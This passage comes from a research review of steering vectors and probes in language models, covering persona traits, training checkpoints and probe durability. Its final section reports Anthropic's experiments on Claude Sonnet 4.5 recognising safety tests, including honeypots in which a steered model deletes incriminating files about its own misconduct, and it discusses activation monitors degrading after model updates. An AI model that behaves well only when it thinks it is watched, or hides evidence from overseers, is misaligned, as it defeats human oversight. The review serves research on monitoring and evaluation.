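In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They then gave the model these self-descriptions, recorded its activations on ten unrelated questions, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The directions also separated adjectives with opposite meanings for each trait. Since Llama supplied both the scores and the activations, the directions capture how the model represents these characters.

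To test steering, Frising and Balcells had the model choose five out of ten statements, half of them typical of extraverts. The best vector steadily shifted the choice from introverted to extraverted statements. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried. Open-ended answers also hardly changed. They judged those answers by reading them, so they could have missed a subtle effect, but CAA vectors show a similar contrast between forced choice and free text.

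Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the same contrast with better controls. They steered four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and measured self-report with two questionnaires and behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In these tasks, a player decides how many cards to turn over, or how far to pump up a balloon, at the risk of a loss that wipes out the gains. They built vectors in nine ways, one of which followed Chen and colleagues' recipe. The table gives the median effect of each kind of vector, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real only if it was at least 3.5.

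| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 |

The vectors built from descriptions of a person failed to steer behaviour in all 40 combinations of method, model and task, even at strengths up to eight times higher, but they succeeded in steering self-reports in 31 of 40. So a model steered to call itself a risk-taker usually didn't take more risks.

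Task instructions seemed to be an exception, since they affected both. But much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for features such as large quantities and response format from the vectors built from task instructions, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained, compared with 74% for the vectors built from the model's own choices.

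Vectors that changed models' behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed their self-reports. This is only weak evidence for separate representations, because Luo and colleagues showed that vectors at right angles can have the same effect. The vectors' separate effects are stronger evidence. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a behaviour vector with a sign-reversed self-report vector, which could make models describe themselves as cautious while taking more risks, or as risk-seeking while taking fewer. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77% of these cases.

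The vectors built from choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they may encode how to play a particular game. This is not enough to conclude that models have one direction for describing risk-taking and another for taking risks. Human risk-taking also differs between areas of life, so a general trait could be real and still explain only part of what a person or model does.

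The altruism vector shows that a vector derived from descriptions of a trait can sometimes change behaviour. Its training questions included dilemmas about charitable giving, which are similar to the Dictator Game. The model also explained its decision in words, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues read each decision from the probabilities of the possible answers. Either difference might explain why the vector changed behaviour. Sun and Zhang didn't report a comparison with random directions.

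Sycophancy may also be more than one trait. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found different directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user. Steering along any one of them had little effect on the other two behaviours. A single "sycophancy vector" may therefore mix these directions in proportions that depend on the examples used to compute it.

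### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies the persona-vector method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It calls a trait *natural* if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait is *steerable* if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. The remaining traits, including any for which the method couldn't produce usable examples, are *intractable*.

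| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss: steerable, natural, intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General character and style | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4 (evil counted separately) |
| Primary school teacher | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Carrying out tasks | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

The natural traits are mostly ones developers want, such as patience and resourcefulness. The models' defaults matched a psychologist's judgement of what is desirable on 16 of 17 clinician traits. Steering had its largest effects on styles the models normally avoid, such as hyperbole and sycophancy.

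These labels are limited evidence about representations. A trait that already scores 90 can't gain more than 10 points, so steering may fail to raise a natural trait's score only because it is near the maximum. Subtracting the vector would have been a better test, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They found that the unsteered score and a check for refusals predicted the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. The audit therefore mostly measures ordinary behaviour, although it does show that steering can amplify most of the traits a model rarely expresses.

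Its most informative case is evil in gpt-oss. The model refused to write evil answers, which left the method without examples. Zeng and colleagues instead built the vector in a publicly available version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original. The average evil score reached 62. As in the surveys of other behaviours, failing to get a vector from a model didn't mean the model had nothing for one to act on. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44, and the model sometimes refused after writing in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content.

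Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they used no random or shuffled vectors, and they describe their claims as behavioural. They likewise caution that the evil vector shows that the influence transfers but doesn't identify a unique direction for harmfulness.

### Role-play, tone and the judge

The opposing prompts create a confound that CAA's question pairs don't have. Both prompts give the model an instruction, so the effect of obeying one should mostly cancel out. But "You are an evil AI" also requires the model to leave its usual character, unlike "You are a helpful AI." The evil vector could therefore contain a general departure from the Assistant as well as anything specific to evil. Beckmann and Butlin mention that persona vectors are not at right angles to each other and shift together during fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. Researchers could check by removing the evil vector's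 component along the Assistant Axis, or by testing whether a vector for playing a pirate also makes a model more evil.

The best reply comes from fine-tuning, where obedience to a role-play prompt can't explain the results. Chen and colleagues trained models on mistaken maths answers that contained no instruction to play a character, and the models became more evil. OpenAI also found its toxic persona feature without using opposing prompts. A general departure from the Assistant could still explain these results, at least in part, since harmful training might cause that too.

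A persona vector may also capture tone or vocabulary. In Sun and Zhang's Dictator Game, when they added the altruism vector at strength 3 instead of subtracting it, uses of the word "utility" fell from 1.5 to 0.02 per answer, and uses of "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that the easiest traits to steer were mostly ones that affect the style or structure of a whole answer, like a formal tone or bullet points. One would expect this if the vectors mainly captured style.

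Defenders can answer that character shows in style, so a vector for altruism *should* make a model say "kind" more often. Some direct evidence also counts against a purely superficial explanation. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed their twelve surface directions, the vectors built from descriptions of people kept about 65% of their effect on self-report. However, no list of surface directions can be complete, and these vectors still didn't change behaviour.

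The judge model can make either problem harder to detect. GPT-4.1-mini both chose the examples for Sun and Zhang's vectors and scored the steered answers. If a judge scores warm phrasing as altruism, warm answers enter the training set, the vector captures warmth, and the steered answers then receive high altruism scores. Zeng and colleagues' study has a related problem, because gpt-oss scored its own answers.

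Researchers have replied mainly by checking their judges. Chen and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows the vectors back through training checkpoints, also includes human checks. Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss and GPT-4.1-mini score the same answers from a third model, and the two sets of scores showed similar trends.

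These checks make a judge less likely to misread the text, but the same text can also mislead people. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector raised the judge's ratings in every game. In the Trust Game, the model decided how much money to send to a partner who had betrayed it before. As the steering strength increased, the model wrote more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, typically around $30. The answers sounded forgiving, so a human rater might well have agreed with the judge.

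## What training checkpoints add and what is lost without them

Most researchers who steer a model have only its final weights, which don't show how training produced them. Suppose that two training runs ended with the same weights. In one, a sycophancy direction formed early, from general text, and stayed the same. In the other, it formed, disappeared, and came back when the developer began to reward answers that people like. Every probe, steering vector and activation patch would give identical results on the two final models, so researchers could not use these methods to distinguish the two histories.

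Experiments on a finished model can provide evidence for the control, specificity, representation and use claims, because all four concern how its current weights respond to inputs and edits. They can't establish an origin claim or show whether a representation persisted after it formed. Researchers can investigate these questions directly with checkpoints, but the two main studies that used checkpoints to determine when steering vectors arise in training reached very different answers.

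### Persona vectors in early OLMo-3 checkpoints

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoints run from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, which uses general text. They built vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

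The usual method for extracting persona vectors needs a model that follows a system prompt, which base models don't do reliably. The team instead described a character called Alex, who was malicious in one version and kind in another, and had each checkpoint continue a phrase such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". As in other persona-vector studies, a language model filtered the continuations before the team took the difference of means. It kept only those that were coherent and showed the trait.

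The typical length of an activation varies widely over pretraining, so a push of fixed length would be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another. To avoid this, the team scaled each push to the model they were steering:

h′ = h + cμ v/‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of that model's activations at the chosen layer, and c is the length of the added vector as a fraction of μ. For three of the traits c was 0.5, and for humour it was 0.3.

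The earliest checkpoints' output was too incoherent, or showed too little of the trait, to yield a vector. From about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining, the method produced vectors that worked. For example, when steered with the evil vector, a checkpoint at 21 billion tokens generated text saying that Alex could get rid of business competitors only by killing them. The traits became steerable at different points, and humour was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining.

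Random vectors and label-shuffled vectors of the same length had little effect. At five checkpoints, the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large, and most of the comparison vectors for sycophancy slightly reduced it. This is good evidence that the real vectors were specific at the checkpoints they came from. The team tried only three comparison vectors of each kind, so no single comparison could give a p-value below 0.25, but the pattern held across all four traits. The team doesn't describe these comparisons for vectors moved between checkpoints.

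The evil direction became usable by the 0.22% mark at the latest. It may have existed earlier, before the model could write well enough for the method to find it. The dates Moskvoretskii and colleagues report are therefore upper bounds on the time of emergence, although they call them lower bounds.

Researchers could measure a direction without relying on fluent output by giving every checkpoint the same texts, written by a finished model, and recording its activations as it reads them. Testing the vector by steering would still require the checkpoint to write. Fixed texts would also prevent differences between checkpoints' vectors from being caused by differences in the material used to build them. When the team sorted the evil continuations by motive, they found that sadism became more common early in pretraining. A vector built from these continuations could therefore change because the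 model writes about a different kind of evil, even if it represents each kind as before.

### Whether the early and late vectors are the same

The team also used each vector to steer later versions of the model. After pretraining, OLMo-3 goes through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains it on example answers, then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Vectors from very early in pretraining still steered the fully post-trained model, and vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects.

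The effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell mainly at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly further. SFT seemed to make the model respond more strongly to the evil vectors. All the vectors in the transfer test came from base checkpoints, so the paper's suggestion that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models can't explain this increase. The SFT model may simply have been easier to steer.

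Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest usable vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is far more than random directions would have, but the vectors are still about 73 degrees apart, and only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the late one. These measurements cast doubt on their conclusion that the same direction persists through every stage and that post-training inherits it.

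Such a small overlap might be enough for successful steering. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, directions whose cosine similarity with the steering vector averaged 0.3 had 73% of its effect. An early vector could likewise steer the finished model through the part it shares with the late vector, while the rest has no effect.

The team's comparison of extraction methods supports the same conclusion. At the final pretraining checkpoint, they built evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector steered the model on all three kinds of text. The team treats them as different directions, so an early vector and a late one can't count as the same just because both steer successfully.

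Researchers could test the claim by splitting the early vector into two parts, one along the late vector and one at right angles to it, and steering the finished model with each part alone. If only the first part worked, a component of the late direction existed early on, which is an interesting but narrower result than the paper's. If the second part also worked, the finished model would respond to more than one direction for evil, as expected if steering vectors aren't unique. Researchers could also test whether an early impoliteness vector makes the finished model more evil, because the vectors for these two traits moved in parallel during pretraining and may both partly reflect general hostility.

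The direction may have persisted in a weaker sense. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were similar throughout, so the direction seems to have turned gradually instead of vanishing and forming again. Whether it is still the same direction after turning 73 degrees is partly a matter of definition. But anyone who wants to apply an audit of a base model to its post-trained version needs to know how much the direction turned.

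The team repeated the study with Apertus 8B, a multilingual Swiss model, using 15 checkpoints from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens. The first checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining, too late to confirm the date of 0.22%. Vectors worked from that checkpoint onward, and most also worked on the post-trained model. The exceptions were evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, which had almost no effect on it. This test used a steering strength of only 0.3 for evil, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness, which may explain part of the difference. If it doesn't, the finding that early evil vectors still work after post-training holds for only one of the two models.

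### Anger late in CrystalCoder's training

A year earlier, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* that steering starts to work much later in training. They built vectors for six emotions in CrystalCoder, a model with 7 billion weights and a large share of code in its training data. The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave weaker results.

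During training, CrystalCoder learned to write angrily on request well before the anger vector worked. She et al. conclude that steerability is a separate ability, which develops once a concept becomes linearly separable in the activations. They found a similar pattern with vectors built from right and wrong answers to reasoning questions, which lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones.

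### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | OLMo-3 study | CrystalCoder study |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Four character traits | Six emotions |
| Activations | Average over text the checkpoint wrote | Last token of prewritten scenarios |
| Vector | Difference of means | First principal component |
| Strength | Fraction of the activation's length | Fixed number, at ten layers |
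| Preparation of checkpoints | None | Brief fine-tuning on dialogue |
| Score | Trait rating from 0 to 100 | Rating relative to the finished model's steered answer |

The extraction method alone could produce a large gap. Suppose the activation differences for two pairs are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their mean is (1, 0), which keeps the small change that both pairs share. The first principal component, calculated without subtracting the mean, is (0, 1), because the differences vary most along the second axis. In CrystalCoder's early checkpoints, the first component accounted for about as much variation as the next few, so it may have been mostly noise. A difference of means might have found a usable anger direction sooner. She et al. say that mean differences can give similar alignment scores, but they leave comparing the steering results to later work.

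Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, provide some evidence that the researcher's tools can affect the apparent date. They gave Pythia models, an older family with public checkpoints, prompts that paired six people or things with tasks and then asked for one of the tasks. When a model answered wrongly, they steered it toward either the correct answer or an answer that a probe picked from the model's activations. The table shows how many errors each method corrected in the model with 1.4 billion weights.

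| Training step | Errors | Correct answer as target | Probe's choice as target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, less than 6% of the way through training, the model already responded well to steering toward the right answer. Someone relying on the probe's choice would have concluded that steering began to work well only later. However, the model itself may also have become more responsive between these two checkpoints, because in the version with 6.9 billion weights, steering toward the right answer corrected 98 of 214 errors at the earlier one and 159 of 182 at the later one. These experiments are about remembering pairs, not emotions, so they make the extraction explanation more plausible but don't test it on CrystalCoder.

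A fixed steering strength could shift the date earlier or later. The CrystalCoder paper describes using a factor of 40 for all its experiments. If a typical activation has length 80 at one checkpoint and 400 at another, the same push is half the activation's length at the first and a tenth at the second. The paper also reports, without investigating why, that the clearest effects came at about 10 for the Crystal models and 3 for Amber, another open model. Nobody has repeated the CrystalCoder experiment with a push scaled to each checkpoint.

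The fine-tuning of each checkpoint is another possible cause. The unmodified CrystalCoder answered an insult with text about a New Zealand band, so She and colleagues had good reason to fine-tune each checkpoint on dialogue first. After fine-tuning, the model answered the same insult by thanking the user for the compliment. The dialogue data may have taught it a politeness that only a strong anger vector could overcome, much as SFT weakened the impoliteness vectors in OLMo-3. In that case, the 68% figure would apply only to the lightly fine-tuned checkpoints, and anger might have been steerable earlier in the base model.

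The scoring also favoured late checkpoints. ChatGPT rated every answer out of 10, using a steered answer from the final fine-tuned model as the example of a 10. An early checkpoint could therefore get a low score if its answer expressed anger differently or more clumsily, even if steering had changed its output.

Both dates could also be right. The OLMo-3 study found large differences between concepts, with evil steerable almost from the start of training and humour barely steerable at the end. Anger might develop later than evil, or a model trained on a lot of code might learn about emotions more slowly. Nobody has tested anger in OLMo-3 or evil in CrystalCoder, and nobody has applied both extraction methods to the same checkpoints. For now, the extraction method is the best-supported explanation for the different dates, but the evidence is indirect. Neither 0.22% nor 68% is a good general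 estimate of when models acquire steerable concepts.

### Directions that move when the weights change

Harmfulness directions in OLMo-3 7B show what checkpoints can reveal and how hard it is to follow one direction through training. Each direction is again the difference between the mean activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A probe along this direction separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly at step 0, when the weights are still random and the model can't have learned anything about harm. It succeeds because the two sets of prompts contain different words. When the harmless prompts are close copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced, accuracy at step 0 falls to near chance. A researcher who has only the final weights can't measure this baseline and could mistake the difference in vocabulary for a learned concept.

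Steering the finished model with these directions works only if they come from later checkpoints. Directions from the start of pretraining tend to make the model incoherent, and scaling them to the length of the activations doesn't give reliable control. Directions from about step 100,000 onward, roughly 7% of the way through the first stage of pretraining, change the refusal rate predictably but modestly. Those from the post-trained versions have much larger effects. These results are consistent with the early date for persona vectors, because the steering test covers only six checkpoints and the directions could have become usable in the wide gaps between them.

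The directions for seven kinds of harm, from violence to privacy violations, rotate at the same points in training, with the largest rotation between the base model and the SFT model. The average activation on harmless prompts also shifts at those points, which suggests that training reorganises the whole activation space and the harmfulness directions move with it.

A vector or probe from one checkpoint may fail at another even though the model still represents the concept. Ravulapalli and Chadha found signs of this when they followed a version of OLMo-3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. A probe trained at the start and then left unchanged fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy, while a new probe trained at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. About half of the first probe's loss therefore came from its being out of date. The rest may reflect information that disappeared or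 became harder to read, but they caution that the comparison doesn't separate the causes cleanly.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on a larger scale. He trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal in a Gemma and a Qwen model, then changed the models but not the probes. A drop counted as large if a probe became at least 5 percentage points less likely to rank a positive example above a negative one. *Quantisation*, which stores the weights less precisely, caused large drops in about 2% of cases, while ordinary fine-tuning with small added matrices caused them in 43%. Across all the changes, probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal.

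Retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also made the old probes work again without labelled examples. He ran the original and changed models on the same texts and fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. After this conversion, all 111 probes that needed repair met his standard, so the information was still present but in a different place.

The same method could help settle whether the early persona vectors persist. Researchers would run an early checkpoint and the final one on the same texts, fit a map between their activations, and use it to map the early vector into the final model's space. If its cosine with the final vector rose from 0.3 to nearly 1, the trait would have kept its position relative to everything else while the space as a whole rotated. If the cosine stayed near 0.3, the encoding of the trait itself would have changed. The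 test would need controls, such as Duan's maps fitted to mismatched texts, because a flexible enough map can make unrelated vectors look alike. The test might also fail because a model at 0.22% of pretraining may differ from the finished one in ways that no linear map can capture.

### Comparing a model before and after a stage

Many developers publish a base model and its post-trained version but no checkpoints in between. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares directions for truth and refusal in such pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth direction changed little. On statements about cities, the base model's vector reversed the post-trained model's true-or-false answers as effectively as the post-trained model's own vector did. The scores were 0.90 and 0.88, where 1 is a complete reversal.

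Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction transferred poorly from the base model to the post-trained model. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal vector made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's vector made it refuse only 8%. Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the truth direction and changes the refusal direction.

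The result for truth is good evidence that a usable direction existed before post-training, but it doesn't show when in pretraining the direction formed. The result for refusal is harder to interpret. The vector comes from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In a base model that seldom refuses, that difference may have more to do with the subject of the prompts than with refusal. The base model could still contain a direction that post-training later used for refusal, and this method might miss it.

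Their experiment also shows that a steering vector can transfer between two models without one having inherited the direction from the other. Besides Meta's post-trained Llama, they tested Tülu 3 SFT, a different model fine-tuned from the same base. Adding the Tülu refusal vector to Meta's model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, although Meta's model isn't descended from Tülu. Either both kinds of post-training drew on something in the base model that the base vector missed, or they arrived at similar directions independently. Successful transfer between two OLMo-3 checkpoints likewise doesn't show whether the later checkpoint inherited the direction or converged on a similar one during later training.

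Another approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and see what the difference does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

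δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ_tuned − hⱼ_original)

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but adding δ to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. One model had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers. When it was steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cats.

The activation differences also helped GPT-5 work out what the fine-tuning had been for. Given the results and five chances to question the models, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 chances.

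Comparing the models from immediately before and after a training stage supports a limited claim about origin, because any difference between them must come from that stage. But Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after broad chatbot-style training. When they mixed the narrow fine-tuning data with an equal amount of web text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. They think the traces are a form of overfitting and warn against using narrowly fine-tuned models as substitutes for ordinary post-trained ones. A method that reveals what a narrow dataset did to a model may therefore reveal nothing about how a commercial assistant became sycophantic.

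### Which models have public checkpoints

The models with public checkpoints are mostly small and come from a few open projects. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) selected OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and two LLM360 models because they had many pretraining checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used OLMo-3 checkpoints from all three stages of pretraining, starting at step 0. Two reports from autumn 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* and *Apertus 1.5*, announce checkpoints from every major stage of training.

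| Family | Weights | During pretraining | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Many, from step 0 | None |
| LLM360 Amber and Crystal | 7 billion | Many | Final chat models |
| OLMo-2 | 1 to 32 billion | Many | SFT, DPO and final model |
| OLMo-3 | 7 and 32 billion | Many, from step 0 in the smaller model | SFT, DPO and final model, plus steps of a separate run on code |
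| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | One per 210 billion tokens in the smaller model | Final model |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | Major checkpoints | One per stage |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | One per major stage | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |

More model families allow a comparison of training stages. *Coopshift* (2026) uses seven with separate base, SFT and later post-trained releases, including SmolLM2, Zephyr and InternLM2. Researchers can easily choose the wrong base model for this comparison. InternLM2 has two public base models, and its SFT model was trained from the one without extra pretraining. A researcher who used the other would attribute some of the effects of pretraining to SFT.

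Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which most steering studies use, don't have public checkpoints from within pretraining. The developers of the leading closed models don't even publish the final weights, so outsiders who want to know when such a model acquired a trait have to extrapolate from open ones. This is risky, because OLMo-3 and Apertus, which are both open, differ in whether early evil vectors work after post-training. Results can also vary with size. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, the larger Pythia models developed a readable representation of the pairs, but the one with 410 million weights didn't. Researchers can use an open model to show that a usable direction may exist before post-training begins, but not to date the trait in a model many times larger with different data. The companies could investigate this if they kept their checkpoints.

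Even a full set of checkpoints usually comes from a single training run. Another run with the same data in a different order might give a different date, and 17 checkpoints from one run can't show how much the date varies. Checkpoints also don't isolate the cause of a change, because a new stage often brings new data, a new objective and a new learning rate at once. In OLMo-2, a probe's accuracy at reading the pairs rose from 78.7% in the base model to 95.3% after SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not conclude that SFT formed the representation, since it may only have made existing information easier to read.

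Finding the cause would require training again with something changed. This might be feasible for the persona vectors, because the data and code for OLMo-3 are public and usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. A team could repeat that part several times with a small fraction of the compute used for the full run. Some repeats could use the same data in a new order, and others could leave out stories about villains, to which Vetter and colleagues traced some misalignment features. If the evil vector appeared late or not at all without those stories, that would be much stronger evidence about its origin than any comparison of existing checkpoints.

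## Reports on frontier models: test recognition and introspection

Most public evidence about steering the leading closed models comes from the companies that train them. Anthropic has published two steering studies that support large claims. In one, the company steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises safety tests. In the other, a researcher added vectors to several Claude models and asked them whether they noticed anything.

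### Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests

Many safety tests use staged scenarios, such as one where a model plays an AI agent at a company and learns from emails that it could delete evidence of its own misconduct without anyone noticing. If the model recognises that the scenario is a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, it may refuse to delete the evidence for that reason and act differently in real use. Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13% of automated audits, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

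A model can mention tests less often while recognising more of them, so counting such remarks is a poor way to measure recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two later Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

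Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes experiments with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario". The team steered against one vector at a time, at every token position, and counted both the model's remarks about tests and its misaligned actions, such as deleting the evidence.

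| Test | Remarks about tests, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios ("honeypots") | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 5% for most vectors, at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

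On the honeypots, every vector reduced the remarks, but only some vectors increased misaligned actions. In the sabotage test, "a few percent" means one or a few responses out of 50. The team also ran 50 longer audits with weaker steering, in which another model played the other parts. Suppressing either the "fake or suspicious content" vector or the fictional-scenario vector increased several kinds of bad behaviour. This behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and the model didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

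For comparison, the team used ten random features from the same autoencoder. On the honeypots, these reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions. In the audits, the strongest effects of the chosen vectors clearly exceeded the range of effects from the random features. These features make a stronger comparison than random directions because they come from the model's own activity.

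The comparison with random features still has gaps. The random features had the same length as the other features, but the four prompt-pair vectors kept different lengths, so the random features aren't a fair comparison for them. Even features of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. The team also chose steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effects that didn't garble the text. And with only ten comparison directions, even a vector that beats them all gets a p-value of about 0.09.

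### What Anthropic could learn from its own checkpoints

Anthropic had checkpoints from the model's post-training, which outsiders lack. The team trained an autoencoder on one checkpoint and confirmed that it reconstructed the activations of others about equally well. They then gave an early checkpoint and the final model the same scenarios and looked for the features whose average activation grew most. On the honeypots, the largest increase was in "fake or suspicious content". They recorded activations only on the prompts for this comparison, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the increase. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

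The team used some judgement in choosing features. Only two of the four it singled out as growing on misalignment tests were among the ten that grew most on the honeypots, and those ten also included features for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, so the growth may partly reflect practice with one style of scenario, and the model might respond less to a test in another style.

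A second method used the checkpoints without any steering vector. The team exaggerated the difference between an earlier model's logits and the final model's:

logits = ℓ_final + α(ℓ_final − ℓ_earlier)

If a token's logit is 1 in the earlier model and 3 in the final one, α = 1 raises it to 5. Sampling from these logits produced more frequent remarks about tests, often earlier in the response. This confirms that the tendency to mention tests had grown, without relying on what any feature means.

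Anthropic concludes that the ability to recognise tests may have been present near the start of post-training and then become more salient. The checkpoints are good evidence that it became more salient, but they can't show when the ability first appeared, because the earliest checkpoint already comes from post-training.

The early checkpoint was also easier to steer. Almost every vector eliminated its remarks about tests, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. The team infers that the final model had improved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. This follows if steering suppressed recognition equally well in both models. But if the final model's recognition was more robust, the same steering may have left more of it intact, which would also keep misaligned actions low.

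The most direct evidence about ordinary behaviour came from unsteered runs. The team sampled the early checkpoint ten times on each of the 100 honeypots and tested whether the activations of the four chosen features predicted the model's actions. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance, even when the team read them from the prompt alone. Because these activations arose without steering, they support the use claim in a way that steering can't. But the prediction was weak, and a correlation doesn't establish cause, since scenarios that look artificial might be easier to refuse for some other reason.

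### Three other explanations

Steering might suppress a model's remarks about being tested rather than its recognition of the test. If a model becomes more careful because it wrote "this appears to be a test", removing that sentence would change its behaviour without affecting any unstated recognition. Anthropic accepts that the results of the longer audits fit this explanation. Donnelly and colleagues describe mixed evidence about how much such remarks matter. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by inserting or deleting such remarks in the models' reasoning, whereas Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects in open models.

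One honeypot response is hard to explain by the removal of a remark about testing. The unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the team suppressed a vector for "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation", the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. There was no remark to remove, so the vector must have acted in some other way. Suppressing it may have weakened the model's unspoken recognition of the test, or it may have disrupted the model more generally. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic calls unusual for natural misbehaviour and a possible sign of degraded reasoning. The random features make general disruption less likely to explain all the results, but this vector was one of the four whose length they didn't match.

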